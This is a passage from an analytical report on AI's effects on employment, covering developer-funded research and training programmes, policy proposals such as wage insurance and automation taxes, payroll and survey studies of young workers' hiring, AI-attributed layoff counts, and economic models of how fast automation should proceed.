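
Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can see what happens to workers after a customer adopts its software. Anthropic may be able to tell from its records that insurers use Claude to assess claims, but not whether the insurers then dismissed their clerks. It concedes that "data from a single company cannot tell the whole story". OpenAI came a little closer to measuring employment in November 2026 with *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork. The study found that clients were asking for new combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. The budget figures cover only work that clients still pay freelancers to do, so they leave out any work lost to AI.

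Anthropic's September 2026 scenarios come with an online tool, *What will our economic future look like?*, in which users can change assumptions such as how quickly firms adopt AI and whether displaced workers find new jobs. In the most extreme scenario, nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026). That leaves about 7% of workers without a job, which would raise unemployment from its June 2026 rate of 4.3% to around 11% if they all kept looking for work.

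Employers have much better data than developers on who lost a job and why, and two bills in the US Senate would collect it. In November 2025 Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) reports that the senators cited Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs. In April 2026 Warner and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced a weaker bill, the *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), which provides for "voluntary disclosure by developers and users of artificial intelligence".

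Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the voluntary bill, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). It is unclear whether any of them would support the mandatory one. Anthropic's policy framework, published six weeks after the voluntary bill, is closer to the mandatory bill that Warner and Hawley proposed. It calls for "reporting requirements" that would cover AI developers, including Anthropic, and other firms. Under a voluntary scheme, the employers that cut the most staff have the least reason to report, so the published totals would probably be too low.

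Compulsory reporting can also change what companies do. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of British listed companies, which cut their carbon emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once the government made them publish the figures. Compulsory reporting may not have the same effect on layoffs. Few investors want a company to emit more carbon, but, as Kathryn Anne Edwards pointed out, some reward job cuts that a company attributes to AI.

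### Research grants, training and fellowships

Anthropic began in June 2025 by offering academics research grants of $10,000 to $50,000 each to study AI's economic effects, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic initiative will fund research into the economic impact of AI* (2025). A year later it committed $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund. In *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), Anthropic said that most grants would be between $5 million and $30 million and that it wouldn't directly fund anything below $1 million, partly because it had found many small grants hard to manage.

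At those sizes the fund can pay for between 7 and 40 projects. Anthropic's suggestions include guaranteed jobs for displaced workers, long-term payments large enough to live on, and a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands a promising training programme to see whether it still works. The fire drill is an especially good idea, because a programme that helps 500 carefully chosen people may fail when 50,000 turn up at once. The difficulty is time, since a large trial can easily take three years and the period covered by Amodei's original forecast ends in May 2030. Anthropic's request that researchers publish what they learn at milestones should help.

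The company's other commitment in June 2026 was $150 million for Claude Corps, which places people early in their careers with nonprofits for a year. In *Introducing Claude Corps*, Anthropic promises 1,000 fellows a salary of $85,000, training in using Claude and a placement at one of at least 400 organisations, such as food banks and youth charities. The first 100 were due to start in October 2026, so it is too early for results. Anthropic says it will measure what the fellows do for their hosts and what happens to the fellows' careers.

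Claude Corps applicants must have less than two years of full-time work experience, so a longtime claims clerk who loses her job at 55 can't apply. The rule fits Amodei's forecast, which was about entry-level jobs. But if AI eliminated enough of those jobs to raise American unemployment from 4% to 10%, about 10 million more people would be out of work, and Claude Corps would have one place for every 10,000 of them. Anthropic describes the scheme as a possible foundation for something much larger, so it is more sensible to judge it as a pilot.

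Claude Corps also introduces hundreds of organisations to Anthropic's product. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) quoted the complaint that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". The suspicion is reasonable, though a food bank that gets a full-time worker for a year at Anthropic's expense is probably better off even if it later pays for Claude.

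OpenAI has aimed to reach far more people at a much lower cost per person. In September 2025 Fidji Simo, then its chief executive for applications, promised that the company would certify 10 million Americans in AI use by 2030, with partners including Walmart. In *Expanding economic opportunity with AI*, she also announced a Jobs Platform that would use AI to match workers with employers.

A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the platform could be ready by mid-2026, according to Fortune (2025), but it is unclear whether it has opened. The first certification courses appeared in December 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI gave £1 million to the King's Trust, a British youth charity, to teach AI skills to up to 25,000 young people over 18 months. That is £40 per person if it reaches all 25,000, compared with $150,000 for each Claude Corps fellow.

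Simo admitted that retraining programmes "have a mixed record" and haven't always led to better jobs or higher pay. Anthropic reads the research similarly, but notes that some short courses preparing people for jobs at particular employers or in particular industries have raised incomes significantly. OpenAI says it is designing its training around what employers need, but a general certificate in using AI doesn't lead to a particular vacancy, so it may not produce similar gains. Anthropic also cites trials of online job-recommendation systems, which had modest effects on whether people found work. These trials are the best available guide to what OpenAI's Jobs Platform might achieve.

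When OpenAI announced the first courses, it cited research that workers with AI skills earn about 50% more than those without. Much of that gap could exist because people who learned AI skills early already had better-paid jobs. Some of it may also exist because few workers have these skills, and a certificate will distinguish a worker less if 10 million people hold it.

Microsoft and Google have promised larger sums, mainly for education. In July 2025 Microsoft said it would give schools, colleges and nonprofits $4 billion in cash and technology over five years. A month later Google promised American universities and nonprofits $1 billion over three years. Both totals include the companies' own technology, which costs them less to provide than customers pay.

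Anthropic's two commitments of June 2026 total $350 million, about two days of its third-quarter revenue. That is enough to find out which policies work, but far too little to replace lost wages. Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise, and it expects most of the money for displaced workers to come through government.

### Policy proposals and who would pay

Anthropic's framework has scenarios for unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above "historical peaks". It has no 25% scenario, though Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* may have left readers thinking it did. Gizmodo inferred that figure from the American rate in 1933.

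At 5%, Anthropic wants the government to expand the investment accounts the government already opens for children at birth, and to let the accounts hold shares in AI companies as well as index funds. Anthropic admits these accounts grow too slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon. Wage insurance would act faster. If a clerk who earned $60,000 could find only a $40,000 job, a scheme that covered half the difference would pay her $10,000 a year for a limited time. American evidence suggests these schemes can pay for themselves because people return to work sooner, but results from Canada and Germany are less encouraging.

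If unemployment reached 10%, unemployment benefits would last longer without Congress having to act, and people who had used them up would receive monthly payments for basic needs. Anthropic says that if unemployment rose above historical peaks, the task would be to replace the income of a large share of the workforce for a sustained period. It lists universal basic income and public wealth funds as possibilities but isn't "ready to advocate specific policies".

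OpenAI had published its own proposals two months earlier, in April 2026, in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. According to The Next Web (2026), they include taxes on automated labour, a public wealth fund partly financed by AI companies, and trials of a 32-hour week. Altman called the paper a starting point. Brookings, an American think tank, nevertheless described Anthropic as the first leading developer to publish an economic policy framework. Anthropic's framework groups its proposals by how bad unemployment gets, but OpenAI published many of the same ideas first.

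| Proposal | Proposed by | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Investment accounts for all | Anthropic | The government, possibly with shares from AI companies |
| Wage insurance | Anthropic | The government |
| Tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff | Anthropic | Taxpayers |
| Basic income, if job losses prove lasting | Anthropic | Undecided. Options include taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use |
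| Public wealth fund | OpenAI | AI companies, in part |
| Four-day week without a pay cut | OpenAI | Employers, unless output per hour rises |
| White-collar apprenticeships | Molly Kinder | Companies that cut young workers |

*Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his June essay, suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. A capital gains tax would fall mostly on people who own shares, including many of Anthropic's staff, while a consumption tax would also take money from workers who have just lost their jobs. A levy on AI use would raise money but do little to prevent layoffs. If an insurer pays $12,000 a year for software that replaces a clerk earning $60,000, a 50% levy adds $6,000, and the insurer still saves $42,000.

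A four-day week at full pay raises hourly labor costs by 25%. Employers break even if AI makes each hour of work 25% more productive. If the gain is smaller, the higher cost gives them another reason to replace workers.

Kinder, who studied AI and work at Brookings, would charge the employers that make the cuts. In Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, she also objected to sending everyone a cheque large enough to replace a displaced software engineer's salary. She argued that few people would keep doing essential jobs for $40,000 or $60,000 if they could live that well without working. Her objection is strong as long as AI does office work but hospitals and building sites still need people. It is much weaker if machines can do those jobs too, and Anthropic is considering a basic income for that situation.

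In its most unusual proposal, Anthropic says it would back firm-level rules and incentives that "manage the pace of displacement" if disruption reaches the 10% level and exceeds what the economy can absorb. The company thus accepts in principle that the state may slow the replacement of workers. But 10% is also the low end of the unemployment rate Amodei forecast in 2025, and rules that started only then would come after millions of people had lost their jobs. Congress could pass the law in advance and have the unemployment rate trigger it, which would fit Anthropic's wish to have responses ready, but it would still not help the first people to lose their jobs.

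### Staged release and Anthropic's training delay

Developers could also give workers time by releasing their products gradually. In February 2023 Altman argued in an OpenAI essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that a gradual transition was better than a sudden one because it would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening, "adapt our economy" and put regulation in place. OpenAI's method was to release a series of increasingly capable systems instead of building in secret and releasing a very powerful one at the end.

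Less than three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-4. In the accompanying safety document, the company warned that GPT-4 or later models might automate some jobs and displace workers, but it didn't present this risk as a reason to wait.

Releasing models in stages gives workers some warning. A clerk who tries an early chatbot can see roughly where the technology is going and may decide not to spend two years training for a similar job. But her employer gets the chatbot at the same time and can automate a little more with each release. How much time she gains depends on the gap between releases, and OpenAI's essay didn't commit the company to a minimum gap.

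No developer is known to have delayed a release to protect jobs, and the best-known delays had other reasons. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in progressively larger versions over nine months because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse.

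The training delay is unlikely to help workers much, even by accident, because employers can keep adopting existing models and six weeks is very short for someone who needs two years to retrain. The delay does, however, complicate Anthropic's argument in June that rules on the pace of displacement must apply to every firm because one that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to its rivals. Five months later, Anthropic slowed down alone, evidently thinking that it could withstand a short delay when the reason was good enough. Its argument may still hold for long delays, since a six-week pause in training costs far less than refusing for years to sell a popular product.

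Anthropic also advises its customers to decide in advance what they will do with the time AI saves, "rather than defaulting to headcount reductions", and says it offers them training and tools for measuring their employees' skills. Customers that ignore this advice can still buy Claude. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says that voluntary action can't replace a government response that holds companies to the same standard.

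### Risk reviews and job-impact assessment

Saeri and colleagues reviewed how large companies in general discuss the risks of AI. Their sample contained the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, used a language model to find and classify passages about 24 kinds of AI risk, and had people check every classification. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of these risks. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none.

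*Unmitigated?* gave companies credit for recognising a risk whether or not they described any response, so it doesn't measure mitigation, and even companies that scored well may be doing nothing. Companies that scored poorly may be managing the risk privately. The sample included only listed companies, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that have published the most about jobs.

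Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. The last will matter to illustrators and writers, but job loss in general isn't among the five. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Companies seem to discuss the risks that regulators and journalists have asked them about for years. Saeri and colleagues also found that the companies that experts consider most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it.

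A Brookings article argued in August 2023 that neither developers' "responsible AI" practices nor the impact assessments that standards bodies were drafting covered the demand for labour. A developer could test an AI agent that handles claims for bias, privacy and security and approve it without asking what would happen to the claims clerks. The article recommended a Job Impact Assessment from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose guidelines the article's authors had helped to write. Anyone, including a union, can use the assessment to look for signs that an AI system will help or harm workers.

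Under these guidelines, benefits don't automatically cancel out harms, because they often go to different people. Cheaper insurance for a million customers would not remove the clerks' losses from the assessment. The developer or the insurer would still have to avoid the harm, reduce it or compensate the clerks. The article acknowledged that the effects on jobs are difficult to forecast, but called this a poor excuse for never asking who will lose.

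Since 2023, developers have begun publishing data on how workers use AI, and Anthropic has produced a plan for three levels of unemployment. Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the Brookings article, is the first-named author of the technical report behind Anthropic's scenarios. But this work describes the whole economy, and none of the programmes above requires a developer to assess a particular product's effect on jobs before releasing it. OpenAI came close to such an assessment in March 2023, when its researchers helped estimate how many workers' tasks GPT-4 could speed up, but they published the estimate three days after the model went on sale.

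## Employment data set against the forecasts

In March 2023, OpenAI researchers helped publish estimates of how GPT-4 could affect people's tasks at work. Payroll records and government surveys now cover more than three years of employment since then. In the United States, AI has not visibly raised total unemployment. It has probably made it harder for people in their early twenties to get hired in some occupations, but the size of its effect is still unclear.

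### Two forecasts in checkable form

None of the dated forecasts about employment has expired yet. The two that are easiest to test both come from Anthropic.

Amodei's forecast comes true if American unemployment reaches 10% by May 2030 and AI is the main cause. In November 2026 the rate was 4%, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). In the Great Recession of 2007–2009 it rose from 5% to 10% in about two years. At that speed, going from 4% to 10% takes nearly two and a half years, so the rise could begin as late as the end of 2027 and still meet the deadline. Low unemployment today is therefore only mild evidence against his forecast. If the rate is still near 4% in late 2028, unemployment will have to rise faster than it did in the Great Recession for the forecast to come true.

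McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he didn't expect AI to make unemployment "noticeably higher" within a year. He didn't define "noticeably", but one percentage point seems a fair threshold. By that standard, his forecast will be wrong if unemployment is above about 5% in July 2027 and workers in exposed occupations account for most of the increase. A recession that affected all workers equally would not refute it. If the most exposed quarter of workers accounted for the whole one-point increase, their unemployment rate would rise by four points, from about 3% to 7%.

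### What the three main studies measured

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of records from the payroll company ADP, provides the best-known evidence on young workers. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab looked at the whole workforce and described their results in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*. In March 2026 Anthropic published a study by two of its economists, Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory, that used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey.

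| Study | Data | Comparison | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Payrolls covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | November 2022 to June 2026 | Employment in the more exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace |
| Yale Budget Lab | Current Population Survey | Change in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT and after earlier technologies | 33 months from November 2022 | Slightly faster change, which began before ChatGPT |
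| Anthropic | Current Population Survey | The most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% with no measured exposure | Before and after ChatGPT's release | No measurable effect on unemployment, and 14% slower hiring of workers aged 22–25 into exposed jobs |

The Stanford team sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. Among workers aged 22–25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). That shortfall combines the 11% fall with the growth these groups missed.

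The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a shortfall of 13%, and a later version reported 16%. Both figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at individual firms. The researchers now prefer a simpler measure, which shows the shortfall growing from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. Comparing the original 13% with the new 19% overstates this growth as six points instead of four, because the two figures come from different methods.

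This measure is also a rough test of Amodei's claim about half of entry-level white-collar jobs. If the shortfall keeps growing at the same pace, it will reach about 36% by May 2030. It would have to grow almost twice as fast to reach 50% by then. Young workers in exposed occupations are an imperfect stand-in for entry-level office staff, and AI may not have caused the whole shortfall. Still, Amodei's number looks too high on this trend, though not absurd.

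Older workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups of occupations, employment of people aged 35–49 grew by about 10%. The gap among young workers came from slower hiring, not from employers pushing out those they already had. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can reproduce what people learn from textbooks and written procedures more easily than what they learn from years of practice, and new graduates have mostly the first kind of knowledge.

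The Yale researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, a shrinking share of people would work in exposed occupations. They found that this share had stayed steady and that the unemployed were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs. The report's data end in the summer of 2025, and the method is coarse. Brookings compares it to an alarm that would detect a burning house but might miss a small fire on the stove. The method could easily miss the Stanford result. If an insurer hires experienced claims clerks instead of 22-year-olds, neither the number of clerks nor the mix of occupations changes.

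Anthropic measured exposure by the tasks people use Claude for at work, giving full weight to automated tasks and half weight to tasks where Claude assists. By this measure, Claude covered 33% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, while the earlier GPT-4 estimates imply that a language model could speed up 94% of them. This gap is one reason to think much of the effect may still be to come.

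Anthropic's study found that the difference in unemployment between the most exposed workers and the unexposed has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. The study could have detected a change of about one percentage point. Young people kept starting jobs in unexposed occupations at a steady rate of about 2% a month, but their rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. The average drop in that rate since ChatGPT's release, 14%, is barely statistically significant, and workers over 25 saw no such drop. TechInformed reported that Anthropic corrected the chart of this result on 8 March because it had swapped the labels of the two groups.

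McCrory repeated the unemployment analysis in July with newer data, according to Lichtenberg, and again found that exposed workers were doing no worse than others. He also noted that hiring of young people into highly exposed jobs had slowed over the previous year. An AI company has an interest in reporting that AI causes little unemployment, but the Yale researchers, who don't sell AI, reached the same conclusion about the totals.

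### Why hiring can fall without raising unemployment

The government counts people as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who can't find a trainee post at an insurer may take a job in a café, stay in an old job or start a master's degree. None of these choices adds to unemployment, though the graduate may well be worse off.

Workers aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the employees in the Stanford data, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022. If the number of young workers in those occupations had grown by 10% instead of shrinking by 11%, total employment would be at most 1.2% higher. Even if all the missing workers were jobless and looking for work, the national unemployment rate would be only about one percentage point higher than otherwise, and many have surely found other work.

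The national unemployment rate is a poor warning signal even for a much larger shock. Anthropic considers a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers doubles from 3% to 6%. That would add only about three-quarters of a point to the national rate, raising it from today's 4% to just under 5%.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

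AI's effect on jobs is hard to measure because the labour market was already weakening when AI arrived in offices. Kathryn Anne Edwards pointed out to Platformer that the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in the spring of 2022 and that the labour market peaked about three months later, before ChatGPT existed. When many people apply for each post, employers can ask for experience or a further degree, and beginners lose out whether or not anyone uses AI. Edwards thinks the weak labour market could explain almost everything happening to young workers, with AI explaining "some of it for some of them".

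Her argument explains the difference between young and older workers well, but explains differences among young workers less well. If employers had simply lost interest in beginners, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in less exposed occupations would probably not have grown by 10%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations. Before any adjustment, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. After adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the relative decline was 17.8 points. Technology companies overhired during the pandemic and later cut back, but the gap persists when the researchers exclude technology firms and computing occupations.

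Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrank the gap much more, to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8.0 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Employers may be hiring fewer young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI is the reason, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. A similar gap in jobs that require no degree slightly favours the AI explanation.

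Caution is also warranted because exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and because the gap is wider in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen describe their findings in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

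The best evidence that AI is partly responsible is that young workers' employment has fallen in occupations where people mostly ask Claude to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use it as an assistant, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Neither high interest rates nor over-hiring would obviously produce that pattern. AI has therefore probably reduced the hiring of young people, but the data can't yet show whether it accounts for a small part of the 19% or most of it.

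### The figures for autumn 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Revisions also removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate still fell from 4.1% to 4%, which can happen because the government surveys employers and households separately.

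In a workforce of about 170 million, 6,000 jobs is a tiny number, but the stall in hiring could matter a great deal to people looking for their first job. CBS News linked the stall to high interest rates and inflation. If those are the cause, young workers will have a harder winter for reasons unrelated to AI, and economists will find it even harder to isolate AI's effect.

The gap in job postings between the most and least exposed occupations narrowed from 40% in July to 29% in September, according to Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026). This is a more hopeful sign, but an eleven-point change in two months mostly shows how unstable the measure is, so it is not good evidence of a recovery.

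### Layoffs attributed to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the layoffs that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 layoffs in November 2026, 71% more than in October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They blamed AI for 20,992 of these, or 28% (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). From January to November, they blamed AI for 142,393 layoffs, 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

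These figures are weak evidence of what AI has done. Employers had attributed 112,713 cuts to AI by the end of July, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). They attributed fewer than 9,000 more in August, September and October combined, then almost 21,000 in November alone. Changes in AI's abilities can't explain that drop and rise. The count depends on when employers announce cuts, which may be planned for years later. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030.

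"AI washing" means blaming AI for job cuts that a company would have made anyway, a practice that investors may reward. Direct evidence of it is hard to find. Bose (2026) reports in *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* that Altman has acknowledged that technology executives often do this. But Bose's source for the remark is a newsletter, and Altman has a reason to want people to blame someone other than AI developers.

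The totals are consistent with AI washing but don't prove it. Announced job cuts attributed to AI rose by almost 90,000 between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same period of 2026, while cuts attributed to other reasons fell from about 1.1 million to 550,000. Companies relabelling ordinary layoffs would produce this pattern, but so would real displacement by AI in a year with fewer other layoffs. Those other layoffs fell partly because government bodies announced 92% fewer cuts.

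An outsider could learn more about a case by checking whether the company names the work that software has taken over and whether it later hires people to do that work. Human Resources Director similarly argues that an AI plan looks much like cost cutting if the company can't name the work it is redesigning.

The count can also be too low because it leaves out jobs that employers never open, where the Stanford researchers found most of the effect. AI probably did cause some of the layoffs attributed to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed graduates in California.

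Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record, compared with 649 a year earlier. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that insurers were now among the companies citing AI and tying it to long-term plans for how work gets done, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). One month of announcements is not a trend, and some of these insurers may be AI washing. But a claims clerk deciding whether to retrain should take the announcements more seriously than the national unemployment rate.

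### What the data imply for responsibility

A duty to compensate people arises only if they have lost something, and so far hardly anyone can show that they lost a job because of AI. Developers can therefore cite the data as a good answer to the charge that they have already caused mass unemployment. A duty to prepare depends instead on what may happen and how long preparation takes. If a clerk needs two years to retrain, and unemployment can double in that time, as it did in the Great Recession, a programme that starts only when unemployment begins to rise will come too late for the first people who need it.

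Low unemployment also makes this a good time to prepare. In June there was roughly one job opening for every unemployed person, according to Lichtenberg. People who retrain in a market like that have jobs to apply for, whereas in a deep recession they might retrain and still not find work.

Anthropic cites a prominent estimate that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to moving abroad, but a decade later most of those jobs had healthy employment growth. Such forecasts are a reason to prepare for more than one outcome and to favour measures that would be useful even if AI's effects turned out to be small, such as the better unemployment insurance that Edwards wants. She asked Platformer whether anyone would act differently if 7.5 million people lost their jobs to AI rather than 7 million. They probably wouldn't, but the difference between 100,000 and 10 million would matter a great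 deal, because help with finding work is of little use when there are too few jobs.

The studies also suggest that developers and governments are preparing to help the wrong people first. Wage insurance and unemployment benefits generally go to people who have lost a job, so they do little for a 23-year-old who was never hired. Claude Corps is aimed at this group but has only 1,000 places. Anthropic's proposal to manage the pace of displacement once unemployment reaches about 10% would miss them almost entirely. A trigger based on how many young people start jobs in exposed occupations would take effect much sooner, and Stanford already plans to update its figures monthly.

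Developers could easily meet one obligation now by publishing detailed data on how people use their models. The best evidence that AI is behind the hiring slowdown depends on Anthropic's records of whether people use Claude to automate work or to assist with it. Brookings asked Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to share such data for individual and business users. With comparable records, economists could check whether the same pattern appears among users of ChatGPT and Gemini, who far outnumber Claude's.

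## Economic models of how fast automation should go

Employment data can show how fast AI is changing hiring, but not how fast it should. Four recent models give reasons to doubt the view economists usually start from, that slowing automation only wastes money. On that view, when an insurer replaces a clerk with cheaper software, the clerk can go and produce something else, the country gets richer, and the government can compensate the clerk out of the gains. In three of the models, employers ignore a cost that falls on other people, which economists call an externality. In the fourth, employers automate at the right speed for the economy as a whole, but the government has no good way to compensate the workers who lose.

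All four are arguments for government policy, mostly taxes. The firms in them are deployers, such as the insurer. The technology gets cheaper or better over time, but none of the models includes a developer that decides what to release and when.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Suppose a claims clerk earning $60,000 loses her job, lives on $30,000 a year while she retrains, and finds work at $50,000 two years later. She would like to borrow against her future pay to get through those two years, but few banks lend to people without a job. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models this problem. In the model, displaced workers wait for a chance to change occupation, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and are permanently less productive in their new work. They also can't borrow enough to cover the temporary drop in income.

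An employer deciding when to automate uses the market interest rate to weigh costs now against savings later. That rate reflects the preferences of people who can save and borrow freely. To the clerk, $1,000 during her retraining is worth far more than $1,000 five years later. Automation cuts her income when she needs it most, while many of its benefits arrive later, after workers have changed occupations. Beraja and Zorzi prove that a government could make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off, by taxing automation and influencing how many workers change occupations. The government therefore has a reason to slow automation even if it doesn't care about inequality.

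They then fitted a more detailed version to American data on routine jobs, such as clerical and factory work, since 1980. Without intervention, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years, compared with 22 at the best speed. To slow it that much, the government taxes investment in automation at about 5%, raises the rate to around 7% over a decade, and then gradually lowers it to roughly zero by year 25. Here the government uses only the tax, so some people do lose. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, other workers lose 0.19%, and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%, or $100 a year for a household that spends $50,000.

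That is a small gain, and in the working-paper version, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) estimated it at about 4%, twenty times as much. The case for some slowing is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular number of years.

The efficiency argument would disappear if displaced workers could borrow freely or change occupation at once. Beraja and Zorzi acknowledge that AI which handles language tends to affect better-paid people, who can borrow more easily. That is a serious objection in the case of lawyers, but a weaker one for clerks with few savings. But they also found larger gains from intervention when the pay gap between automated and other occupations opened faster than it did historically, as it may well with AI. The 22-year figure is not a target for AI.

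The model also fits young workers badly. In the model, new workers can choose any occupation when they start, so automation does them little harm and the tax costs them a little. But in the Stanford payroll data, workers aged 22–25 are the group whose employment has fallen behind.

Governments could instead give displaced workers money. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the benefit of the tax would cost about $19,000 for each worker in an automated occupation, or $1.1 trillion in total. That is about 40 times the cost of indefinitely running Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lose their jobs to trade, at its 2022 budget.

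### A tax that fades

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) starts from fairness. In its model, a person whose job a machine can do earns only what the machine costs. If software that does an insurance clerk's job costs $50,000 a year, no insurer will pay a clerk more than that. A 10% tax on the software raises its cost to $55,000, so every clerk still in the job earns $5,000 more. The government shares the tax revenue equally among everyone.

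A tax on automation leads employers to use less of the technology than they should, but the loss is small when the tax is small because it deters only the least valuable uses. Suppose employers could automate 1,000 jobs, with savings spread evenly from nothing to $20,000 a year per job. A yearly tax of $1,000 per automated job stops them from automating the 50 jobs with the smallest savings, and the economy gives up an average of $500 a year on each. The tax raises $950,000 a year from the other 950.

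Lehr and Restrepo derive a formula for the best tax at each date. For a single occupation, and leaving out a similar term for the workers who gain from the technology, it comes to

tax rate = (W ÷ M) × (V − 1) × E

W is the total pay of workers still in the disrupted job, and M is what employers spend on the technology. V is the value to society of giving those workers an extra dollar, compared with giving it to an average person. E is the percentage by which those workers' wages fall when employers use 1% more of the technology.

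Suppose W equals M, a dollar is worth 25% more to the disrupted workers than to the average person (V = 0.25), and E is 0.3. The tax is 1 × 0.25 × 0.3, or 7.5%. If, ten years later, total pay in the job has halved and spending on the technology has doubled, W ÷ M is a quarter and the tax falls to about 1.9%, even with V and E unchanged. The tax falls because most of the people it was meant to help have left the job, which also makes it a poor way to help them.

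Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the optimal tax on automating routine jobs in the United States was 7.5–10% between 1985 and 1995, falling to 1% by 2020 in the scenario with the quickest phase-out. They infer that only 2.7% of affected workers moved to undisrupted work each year, a rate that would leave about three-quarters still in disrupted work after a decade. Automation reduced these workers' welfare by 1–3%, but with the tax they would have lost nothing and might have gained up to 1%.

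This argument fails if the government can identify displaced workers and pay them directly. Lehr and Restrepo agree that direct payments would be better, because the payments would help the same people without discouraging useful technology. But they argue that governments are bad at finding the right people. They cite an estimate that for each dollar workers lost to trade, payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance rose by less than a cent. AI would probably make the task harder, since even employers may not know which job cuts it caused.

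A tax that keeps wages up in a shrinking occupation may also lead people to stay in it. When Lehr and Restrepo allow for this, the tax still starts above zero but falls sooner. If workers respond very strongly to pay, the government should later subsidise automation for a time to encourage them to leave.

The historical rates may also not suit AI because AI could save employers more money. Lehr and Restrepo assume that automating routine jobs eventually saves about 30% of the cost. An insurer that replaced a $60,000 clerk with $12,000 software would save 80%, so a 10% tax on the software would hardly deter it. Even with the tax, the clerk would have to work for $13,200 to match the software's cost.

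The timing of the tax matters as well as its size. In both sets of calculations, the tax starts when automation starts and has most of its effect in the early years, whereas Anthropic's proposal to manage the pace of displacement would take effect only when unemployment reached about 10%.

### Layoffs and lost customers

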